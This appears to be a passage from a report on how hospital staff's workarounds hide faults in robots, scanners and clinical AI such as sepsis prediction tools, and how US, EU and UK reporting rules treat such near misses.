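Within one hospital, the number of reports also depends on how much work staff do to keep faults from having an effect. An invented example makes this easier to see. A hospital has a fleet of delivery robots, and its staff report half of the faults they do not compensate for, since these cause late deliveries and complaints. They report only 2% of the faults they do compensate for. If there are N faults in a year and staff compensate for a share c of them, then

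reports = N × [(1 − c) × 0.5 + c × 0.02]

In 2027 the robots have 1,000 faults, and staff compensate for 95% of them. The 50 faults they don't compensate for produce 25 reports, and the other 950 produce 19, for a total of 44.

In 2028 a bad software update doubles the number of faults. Ward staff respond by having someone walk with the robots at busy times, and they now compensate for 98% of the faults. In 2029 the supplier repairs the software and the number of faults falls back to 1,000, but the hospital has cut its porters' hours, and staff compensate for only 85% of them.

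| Year | Faults | Share compensated | Faults left uncompensated | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 44 |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 98% | 40 | 59 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 85% | 150 | 92 |

The robots were at their worst in 2028, and the repair in 2029 worked. The extra reports in 2029 came from the cut in porters' hours. A manager who saw only the reports would think the robots had got a little worse in 2028 and much worse in 2029, and might well complain to the supplier about the repaired software.

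The reports do not track late deliveries reliably either. There were more reports in 2028 than in 2027 but fewer uncompensated faults, so patients and wards were slightly better served in 2028. The improvement took staff time, and the reports do not show how much. Staff compensated for 1,960 faults in 2028, up from 950 in 2027.

The number of reports depends as much on the reporting rate as on the number of faults. If a successful campaign in 2027 had led staff to report 10% of the faults they compensated for instead of 2%, the hospital would have had 120 reports instead of 44, with the same robots, porters and late deliveries. Jones makes this point about Pennsylvania, where a rise in reports more often means that staff are recognising and reporting more events than that more events are happening. A hospital that rewarded wards for having few reports would penalise those that took part in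 the campaign.

The 50% and 2% are guesses, and the chart reviews suggest that 50% is too high. If both rates were ten times lower, every total would be ten times smaller, but the manager would draw the same wrong conclusions. The formula also assumes that someone notices every fault. That is roughly true of a robot stuck in a corridor, but when staff miss a mistake in a drafted note, they neither compensate for it nor report it. For decision tools, there could therefore be few reports even if many faults reached patients.

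A hospital cannot work out from the total number of reports alone both how often a system fails and how often staff compensate. With these reporting rates, 44 reports could come from about 480 faults if staff compensated for 85% of them, or from nearly 1,500 if they compensated for 98%. Sorting the reports by whether staff had caught the fault in time would help only if the hospital knew how often staff report each kind. To find that out, it would need a count of faults that does not depend on anyone reporting them.

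## What usage logs and performance figures show when staff compensate

A delivery robot's software logs each trip, a barcode system each scan, a drug cabinet each override, and a decision tool each alert and which button the doctor clicked in reply. These logs take staff no time and continue through nights and busy shifts when nobody would write an incident report. They also include uses when nothing went wrong, so a hospital can calculate rates such as failures per thousand trips. But the logs cover only what happens at the machine, and their figures can stay the same, or even improve, while staff do more and more to make up for faults.

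### Trips completed

Suppose a hospital's robots start 1,000 trips in a month. They finish 920 without help and 70 with help from staff, and the other 10 fail. Each of the 70 assisted completions takes staff six minutes on average. The dashboard counts all 990 finished trips and shows a 99% completion rate. It doesn't show that the unaided completion rate is 92% or that staff spent seven hours on rescues.

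The next month, builders narrow a corridor and the robots need help twice as often.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without help | 920 | 850 |
| Completed after help | 70 | 140 |
| Failed | 10 | 10 |
| Completion rate on the dashboard | 99% | 99% |
| Unaided completion rate | 92% | 85% |
| Staff time spent on rescues | 7 hours | 14 hours |

Staff now do twice as much for the robots, but the figures on the dashboard have not changed. If staff stopped helping, the completion rate would drop to 85%, and the robots would seem to have suddenly got much worse.

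The 99% figure is a good measure of whether a ward will get its delivery, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many porters the hospital could do without.

Manufacturers' published totals have the same weakness. Diligent Robotics told Proof News that nearly 100 of its Moxi robots had completed over 1.3 million tasks since 2019. In 2024 it reported more than 100,000 autonomous lift rides. Both counts may be accurate, but neither comes with the number of attempts or how often a person helped.

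#### Time saved

Delivery robots create work for staff even when they never get stuck. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (October 2026), Siwek and Świetlicka replayed transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in a simulated hospital. In their model, porters had to load the robots, receive the goods, coordinate trips, help with cleaning and deal with breakdowns during the same shifts as their own deliveries.

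In the first set of experiments, two robots used 56.4 minutes of staff support a day for every 100 beds. Porters' idle time in stretches of at least ten minutes, which a hospital might use for other work, fell by 11.5 minutes before deducting the support time. The share of deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.37 percentage points. The robots completed trips throughout, so a dashboard would have shown them in steady use.

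In one scenario from a later version of the model, two robots made about 275 deliveries in 30 days, and staff time works out to roughly six minutes per delivery. For a laboratory sample, the model assumes one minute to load the robot, a little under one to receive the sample, about two to coordinate the trip and two to help clean the robot afterwards. Breakdowns add only about 15 seconds to the average, because the model assumes that 2% of trips fail and each failure takes 12 minutes to fix. On these assumptions, even a complete log of rescues would leave out nearly all the time staff spend on the robots.

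A person would need almost ten minutes to load, carry and hand over the same sample on an average route. Each robot delivery therefore frees only three or four minutes of a porter's time, not the full ten, and the porter must still walk to meet the robot at each end. Siwek and Świetlicka also distinguish completed deliveries from freed porter time, and freed porter time from extra patient care. Porters cannot use the time they save for clinical tasks such as giving injections.

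The support times are assumptions, and a hospital with a quicker loading routine would do better. The porters in the first experiments were also busy for less than half their shifts, so there was little staff shortage for the robots to relieve. The building affected deliveries far more than the robots did. In one scenario, doubling lift capacity cut late or incomplete deliveries from 55% to 3%, while adding two robots changed the figure by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Delivery times could therefore easily reflect a hospital's lift capacity more than the performance of its robots.

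### Scan rates and overrides

Spare patient barcodes inflate a ward's scan rate. Suppose nurses give 1,000 doses and the system logs a matching patient scan for 950, but for 100 of those the nurse scanned a spare barcode on the medicine cart. The scan rate is 95%, though nurses scanned the patient's own wristband for only 85% of doses.

The ward manager then throws away the spare barcodes without replacing the unreadable wristbands that made them necessary. Nurses give those 100 doses unscanned, and the scan rate falls to 85%, though the scanner protects as many patients as before. The new figure is more accurate, but a manager who sees only the drop may well tell the nurses to try harder, and they will probably start using spare barcodes again.

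The log does contain some clues to workarounds. If a nurse scans six patients' barcodes in a minute and a half, she has probably not walked to six beds. An analyst could look for such bursts, or for wristbands that staff have printed several times. Both signs can have innocent explanations, such as a shared room or a wristband lost in the shower, so they are better for choosing which ward to visit than for disciplining anyone.

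An override leaves an entry in the log, but the entry does not show whether the system was right. For example, two hospitals could have identical logs showing that doctors overrode 180 of 200 alerts. At one hospital, all 180 alerts may have been wrong, and the overrides protected patients from needless treatment. At the other, 30 of the 180 may have been right, and the doctors wrongly dismissed them.

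The choices on the screen may not separate these cases either. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis alert that clinicians can agree with, disagree with or dismiss. The six clinicians interviewed, who had all used the alert, regarded it as useless or even as an intimidating competitor. Six people recruited through colleagues cannot represent a profession, and the researchers went on to build their own alternative. But a doctor who thinks a tool is useless will probably dismiss its good alerts along with its bad ones, so her dismissals reflect her opinion of the tool more than the patient's condition.

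A hospital might instead count the alerts that staff acted on, perhaps by checking whether a doctor ordered antibiotics within an hour. This can overcount, since the doctor may have been about to order them anyway.

### Correct alerts that look wrong

Comparing each alert with what happened to the patient can mislead, because staff may have changed what happened. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A patient gets a high score, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. Anyone who compares the score with the outcome will count a false alarm, so the staff's work hides a success of the software rather than a fault.

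The effect can be large. Suppose a tool raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would go into shock if nobody acted. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that prove correct, is 40%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, an evaluator will find shock in 10 of the 100 patients and calculate a positive predictive value of 10%. The calculated value falls as the alerts help doctors prevent more cases, and would be 2% if they prevented 38.

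Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the positive predictive value an evaluator would observe was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital might respond by altering or abandoning a tool that works.

They also offer a correction:

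true positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the tool ÷ share of patients with an alert)

The tool's effect is the change it causes in the share of all patients who suffer the outcome. In the invented example, it prevents 30 cases among 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.03. One patient in ten has an alert, so the correction gives 0.10 + (0.03 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, which is correct.

The arithmetic is simple, but no log records the tool's effect. The hospital must estimate it from how many more patients have been treated since the tool arrived and how well the treatment works. The estimate has to account for everything that influences both who gets treated and who gets worse, and the hospital can never be sure that it does. The method also applies only to tools that make a single prediction for each patient, but many sepsis models produce a new score every 15 or 20 minutes.

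Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this could endanger those patients once staff rely on the tool. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend an easier step, which is to measure how consistently staff follow the tool's advice. If they nearly always follow it and the tool seems to raise many false alarms, some of those alarms may have been for patients whom staff saved.

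### Models that pick up doctors' suspicions

Staff can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor at Duke suspected this was happening with Sepsis Watch because its calls tended to come after doctors had ordered blood cultures. Researchers use the term "label leakage" for cases where a model picks up such signs of doctors' own suspicions.

The best evidence on label leakage concerns a sepsis model that the electronic records company Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to *Physiological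 Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, Epic's model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic and the researchers were partly measuring different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he thought was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but a warning is useful only if it arrives in time.

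#### Scores before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing matters. They tested Epic's model three times on 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020 at the University of Michigan's hospital, each time using the highest score a patient had reached before a certain point. The last test stopped at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

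| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The accuracy in the first row suggests a good product, but in the last row it is no better than chance. The last row matters most to a hospital that wants early warnings, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues tested each kind of order separately, leaving out predictions made after the blood culture order reduced accuracy most, to 0.53. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

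Label leakage does not explain the whole decline, because a model has less data early in a stay and fewer chances to produce a high score. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Between the second test and the third, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So more than half of the decline might have happened to any model, and leakage is a plausible explanation for the rest. Whatever the cause, the decline would matter to a hospital that had bought the model to catch sepsis early.

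The last test may also be too strict. A doctor who orders a lactate test may have only a vague worry, and even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert could well help the patient by prompting a second look or a faster response. Epic replied through Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published evidence of its benefits. Such benefits would be a reason to measure patient outcomes, which a high AUROC cannot show.

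#### Predictions that come true because staff believe them

A prediction can also prove accurate because staff act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a machine that does the work of the lungs only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a transplant patient a 9% chance, so the hospital does not offer the machine, and the patient dies, as predicted. When the developers retrain the model on patients like this one, it predicts a 0% chance of survival. In the log, the model would appear nearly always right about such patients, but none of them would have received the treatment that might have saved them.

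### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model that hospitals train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the doctors' first orders.

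This is a real improvement, and it would be unfair to judge the new version by the 2024 results. But many hospitals have yet to benefit from it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count for the model to use. If a hospital counted those cases as missed, the share of sepsis cases caught would be below 60%.

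#### Who counts as having sepsis

Staff also influence which patients count as cases. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the software and the staff both miss a patient, that patient isn't counted as a case, and the miss doesn't lower the measured accuracy of either. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient a case, and the alert is then counted as correct. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) criticises the definition of sepsis for children on similar grounds, because it treats a doctor's order for a microbiological test as evidence of a suspected infection.

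Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since doctors were receiving the new model's alerts during the study. They were reassured that the sepsis rate did not change when the new version arrived. That is limited reassurance, because all four health systems had already been using the old version's alerts, which could have influenced the earlier rates in the same way.

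Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, tested the new model in silent mode, so it produced scores that staff could not see or react to. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range that Wong and colleagues reported. This suggests that doctors' reactions to the alerts did not explain most of the model's accuracy elsewhere. The comparison is loose, because Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients and the two studies defined sepsis slightly differently. Silent mode also does not prevent label leakage, because doctors still order tests that are available to the software.

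#### One score per patient or every score

Tuttle and colleagues also found that the AUROC of 0.86 depended on how they scored the model. Like most evaluators, they had first reduced each stay to a single score. For a patient with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so the calculation ignored any earlier false alarms. They then judged the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24.

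Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for several hours if they judge it to be wrong. When Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced alerts that would have been correct. Muting makes frequent alerts bearable, but a hospital that tests its model without muting is not measuring how the tool performs as staff use it.

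Figures for how early a model warns need similar care. Wong and colleagues found that, in the cases it caught, the new version typically first warned 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset. By that standard, a warning four hours before onset would come three hours too late. People reading a written case may act sooner than a busy doctor would, so the time of the doctor's first order is a better benchmark. The typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

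### What to add to a log

A delivery robot's log should at least record which trips involved help. The software can detect some help, such as when someone takes over with a joystick, but it cannot detect a porter moving a bed out of the robot's way. A hospital could estimate the rest by watching a sample of stops. If staff help at 30 of 100 observed stops, and the log shows 400 stops a month, staff probably help about 120 times a month. The sample would provide the independent count of faults that incident reports lack, and the observer could also time how long the help takes.

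A senior doctor or pharmacist could review a random sample of overridden alerts against patients' records and judge whether each alert was right, given what staff knew at the time. Fifty cases a month would not catch rare mistakes, but they would distinguish a tool that is wrong nine times in ten from one whose good advice doctors are ignoring. For prediction tools, the log should keep the original score, the time of the alert and the times of the doctors' first orders. Patients' records already contain most of this information, and Kamran and colleagues needed little else to show that Epic's first model was warning doctors about patients they were already treating.

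A robot's log does not show when staff quietly bypass the robot, because it has no entry for a sample that a nurse carried by hand. Comparing the log with the laboratory's records would help. If the laboratory received 3,000 samples in a month and the robots delivered 400, someone should find out how the other 2,600 got there.

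## What current rules and reporting schemes ask for

If a hospital found in its logs a fault that staff had caught and fixed, American and European rules would seldom require it to tell anyone. Manufacturers do have to report some faults that hurt nobody, but only once they have heard about them.

An invented case helps to compare the rules. One night a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous, but the software in the bedside monitor does not sound the alarm it should. A nurse happens to glance at the screen, recognises the rhythm and treats the patient in time to prevent harm.

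### Device reporting in the United States

The FDA puts most of the duty to report on the monitor's manufacturer. Under the federal rule as of June 2026 (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after it learns "from any source" that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again.

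The nurse's quick action does not cancel this duty. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) addresses cases where a health worker notices a malfunction and steps in before it can harm the patient. The manufacturer should still report the event if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm, and should document that the patient was not seriously injured this time. An alarm that failed to sound for a dangerous heart rhythm would almost certainly qualify. The guidance is not binding, but it deals with workers compensating for malfunctions more directly than most official documents do.

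According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital must report a death that it suspects a device caused to both the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, and send the FDA a summary of these reports every January. It does not have to report malfunctions, even those likely to cause a death if they happened again, but it may do so voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's reporting programme. The nurse and her employer would therefore break no FDA rule if they told nobody about the alarm.

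According to the FDA's history of the rule, manufacturers and importers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions since December 1984. Congress extended reporting requirements to hospitals through a separate law in 1990.

The FDA may want to know about the silent alarm, and the manufacturer may have to report it, but both depend on someone at the hospital voluntarily reporting it first. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses seldom tell anyone about the problems they fix, so the manufacturer will probably not hear of most such events.

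However, the nurse could start this process without filling in a form. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a fault in a device. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint to decide whether it has to be reported, and the FDA treats the whole company as aware of an event once any part of it is. A remark to the company's engineer on the ward could therefore start the 30 days. The manufacturer must then investigate and make at least one written request for any information it lacks. That information can be hard to get. The guidance includes a question written from the point of view of a manufacturer who calls hospitals and finds that sometimes "no one wants to talk to me".

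The manufacturer also decides whether the fault would be likely to do serious harm if it happened again. The better staff are at catching a fault, the easier it is to argue that nobody needs to report it, so their work can still hide it. Suppose that nurses have noticed in time the last 20 times an alarm failed to sound. A cautious manufacturer would reason that the next nurse may be in another room, but a less cautious one might treat the 20 rescues as evidence that the fault rarely hurts anyone.

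### Decision software that is not a device

These duties apply only to medical devices. Much of what hospital staff work around is not legally a medical device, including robots that carry linen and some of the software that advises doctors. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and the FDA issued its latest guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026.

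A tool has to meet four conditions to escape regulation, which the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* summarises:

1. It does not analyse medical images, diagnostic signals or patterns in them.
2. It displays, analyses or prints patients' data or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
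4. It lets the professional review the reasoning behind a recommendation, so that they need not rely on the software alone.

Google's eye-screening software would fail the first condition because it reads photographs of the retina. Sepsis scores are harder to classify because they inform time-critical decisions. The FDA's earlier guidance treated software for such decisions as a device. National Law Review reports that the agency has now removed most of that language but left it in at least one place, possibly by oversight. Hardian Health, a consultancy, argues in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that little has changed, because software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still on the agency's list of devices.

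Hardian Health's reading seems safer. If a 24-hour prediction makes software a device, so should the four-hour sepsis prediction that Sepsis Watch gave nurses at Duke. Those nurses also saw a coloured card with no reasons attached, which would be hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

The fourth condition frees software from regulation partly because a doctor can check its reasoning and reject a bad recommendation. But the manufacturer then has no duty to tell the FDA about the recommendations that doctors reject, or about those they should have rejected but didn't. This makes compensated faults harder to learn about, because the FDA has the least means of counting mistakes in the tools that depend most on staff to catch them.

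There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion, because regulating every program that displays a guideline would be slow and expensive, and doctors have always used reference books that contain errors. The case is weaker for AI-written drafts, because physicians seem to miss many of the errors in them. At the meeting that Healthcare Innovation covered, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said that no federal structure exists to vet many of the AI tools now in wide use. He did not think a federal rule would necessarily help, because the technology changes faster than the rules could.

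In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how users' interactions with a device affect its performance. That is the right question for finding where workers compensate for a device's failures, but a request for comments does not require manufacturers to count anything.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, which here means the hospital. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the outcomes that make an incident serious:

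- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" such an outcome, according to the wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. This excludes near misses such as the silent alarm, which the nurse caught by looking up.

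The European Commission published draft guidance on the definition of a serious incident in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), the Commission took comments until 7 November and expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The draft defines indirect harm broadly. If software analyses a scan wrongly and a patient is seriously harmed because a doctor relied on the analysis, the error can count as a serious incident even though the doctor made the final decision. It does not count if the doctor spots the error. A hospital with careful doctors would therefore have fewer serious incidents than one with careless doctors using the same software.

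The draft is stricter once harm has occurred. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the hospital must inform the provider "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. Until the authorities have been told, the AI system must also not be changed in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Nothing comparable protects the evidence of a fault that staff fixed. For example, when a doctor corrects an AI-generated draft and signs it, the original may be gone within a minute.

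#### The older law on medical devices

The AI Act's definition has limited bearing on a heart monitor, because paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 73* limits notification for AI in medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing describes this as a way to avoid duplicate reporting, since device law already has its own reporting duties. Harm to patients therefore comes under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017.

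That regulation has the wider test, requiring manufacturers to report incidents that led, might have led or might lead to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The silent alarm would probably qualify, as it would in the United States. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of lesser incidents if it could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This requirement is useful for faults that staff keep catching, because each one may look unimportant on its own.

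But the manufacturer again has to learn of the event first. The regulation requires national governments to encourage health workers to report suspected serious incidents, and lets each country decide whether to make reporting mandatory.

#### Monitoring and human oversight

Hospitals' duties under the AI Act will extend beyond reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, to give the provider information for its own monitoring after sale. A hospital must also tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

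This duty does not depend on anyone having been hurt. If nurses were rescuing patients every week because alarms had failed to sound, the hospital would have a strong reason to report a risk. But the same provision also requires the hospital to suspend use of the system, so a safety manager who relies on a flawed but helpful tool may hesitate to record that it presents a risk. Suspension is sensible for a dangerous monitor, but for software that makes small, frequent mistakes that staff usually correct, the provision offers no obvious option between a formal warning and ordinary feedback to the provider.

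The rules on human oversight also leave a gap in reporting. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. The system's design must let them disregard or reverse its output, so a doctor who corrects a wrong draft is doing what the law intends. This protects patients, but because the correction counts as oversight working properly, nobody needs to report it.

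The duty of support might also force hospitals to find out how long it takes to check a high-risk system's outputs, which few now know. A nurse who must check every output needs time to do it, and a hospital that gave her none would struggle to show that it had supported her.

#### When these duties begin

Most of these provisions are not yet in force. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates. The duties for high-risk systems on the Act's own list of uses, such as employment and education, begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU delayed the duties because technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

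The article on serious incidents has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions defining those systems do not apply until the later dates. In practice, a hospital has nothing to report under it yet.

Older products may remain exempt from the new obligations for much longer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a type and model lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A decision tool that a hospital buys in 2027 could fall into this group. Providers are also still waiting for a template for monitoring plans, which the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

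Most of these rules could stop applying to medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to move them to the part of the Act where sector law sets most of the requirements.

The July 2026 amendment has already made that change for machinery, which probably includes many delivery robots. Holistic AI's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reports that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, including those on monitoring and serious incidents, and that these should apply by August 2028. Even then, the requirements would cover few of the faults in a hospital basement. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, AI used only for efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that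 stops a robot before it hits a patient should therefore qualify, but route-planning software that leaves the robot stuck behind a bed probably would not, even if it takes up a lot of porters' time.

### The United Kingdom

British rules are closer to EU device law than to the AI Act. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had to report incidents that led or might have led to a death or serious deterioration in health. Hospital staff can report a faulty device to the regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. The health service in England also runs Learn from Patient Safety Events, a national system for recording incidents that harmed a patient or could have done so. The silent alarm belongs in that system because it could clearly have caused harm. The case for recording that a porter freed a robot carrying clean sheets is weaker, because it is harder to say which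 patient was at risk.

### Voluntary channels

Voluntary schemes invite a wider range of reports than the rules require. The broadest is ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical technology since 1972 and has had a separate route for AI since August 2026. ECRI asks for suspected errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, including those caught before they reached a patient. It accepts problems from operational as well as clinical use, so a nurse could reasonably report a problem with a scheduling tool.

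Reporting to ECRI is free and confidential. Its clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which addresses a common complaint among people who file reports, that they never hear what happened next. ECRI may also warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The scheme does not help with faults that hospital staff miss or blame on something else. A doctor who has just added a missing allergy to a letter also has to decide that the omission is worth reporting to an outside organisation, and then find time to report it.

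Some hospitals ask frontline staff for the same information. Duke Health is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark an event as involving AI, according to Healthcare Innovation. It has also opened an inbox for AI problems unrelated to safety, which go to the team that governs its algorithms. Clinicians who understand AI help review the safety reports and work with the people responsible for each tool to find what caused the event.

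The inbox may be more useful than the flag for reporting small faults. A doctor who corrects the same wrong phrase every morning may not consider the error a safety event, but might well send a two-line complaint about it. Duke's Nicoleta Economou counts omissions, disrupted workflows and over-reliance among the early warnings that ordinary reporting tends to miss. Duke has not published how many messages the inbox receives or what has changed because of them.

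MedStar Health has a similar flag. Ratwani called it "a weak solution" but thinks hospitals need something they can use immediately. MedStar plans to add regular tests of its AI tools, modelled on a test that American hospitals use for their decision-support software. These tests could find faults that no nurse has noticed or reported.

Ratwani also noted that contracts for electronic records typically protect the supplier from liability, so the hospital bears the cost when something goes wrong. He sees the same arrangement emerging for AI. Suppliers protected this way have less to lose from faults that doctors quietly correct, and less reason to ask about them.

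In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance encourages hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially, with identifying details removed. The Joint Commission's involvement gives the guidance some weight because hospitals care about accreditation, but following it is voluntary.

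The National Academy of Medicine (2026) is working on a national strategy through its initiative Patient Safety in the Era of AI, which began with a meeting in Washington in March 2026 and will invite public comment on a draft. The announcement is mostly about how AI could prevent harm. It sets up no way to report harm or near misses that AI causes, though the strategy could still recommend one.

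### Is harm the right threshold?

It is easiest to see how the rules differ by comparing the silent alarm with a more ordinary fault, such as the discharge letter where a doctor put back a missing penicillin allergy.

| Scheme | Silent alarm, caught by a nurse | Missing allergy, added by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | The manufacturer must tell the FDA, if it hears of the fault and judges serious harm likely next time. The hospital need not report. | No duty, unless the software counts as a device |
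| EU device law | The manufacturer must tell a national authority, if it hears of the fault. Duties on hospital staff vary by country. | No duty, unless the software counts as a device |
| EU AI Act, once in force | Not a serious incident. The hospital must warn the provider and authorities if it sees a wider risk. | The same, if the software is high-risk. Otherwise no duty |
| British device rules | The manufacturer must tell the regulator, if it hears of the fault. Staff may report through Yellow Card. | No manufacturer's duty, unless the software counts as a device |
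| ECRI's network | Anyone may report | Anyone may report |

American and European device rules require manufacturers to report some faults that could have caused harm, even if staff caught them in time. The duties that apply only after actual harm are mainly those of American hospitals and the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. However, manufacturers are responsible for reporting the faults that staff catch, and they aren't there to see hospital staff compensate for them.

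The strongest reason for leaving hospitals out is the number of reports they would file. If ambient scribes make two errors per patient, a hospital whose 500 doctors each see 20 patients a day would have 20,000 errors a day to report. If the doctors reported them all, this one hospital would pass Pennsylvania's total for 2025 in 17 working days. No regulator could read that many reports, and the few that described a dangerous fault would be hard to find among those about misheard names and clumsy sentences.

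A threshold of death or serious injury is also fairly easy to apply. The inspector general found that hospitals already miss or fail to report many events that meet it, so a lower threshold might add paperwork but little knowledge. And a legal duty to report every workaround would force nurses who scan spare barcodes to document their own breach of procedure.

These are good reasons not to require a separate report for every corrected fault, but weaker reasons to ask hospitals for nothing. Software can repeat a fault wherever the same version runs, so a regulator could learn a good deal from a monthly count of corrected faults.

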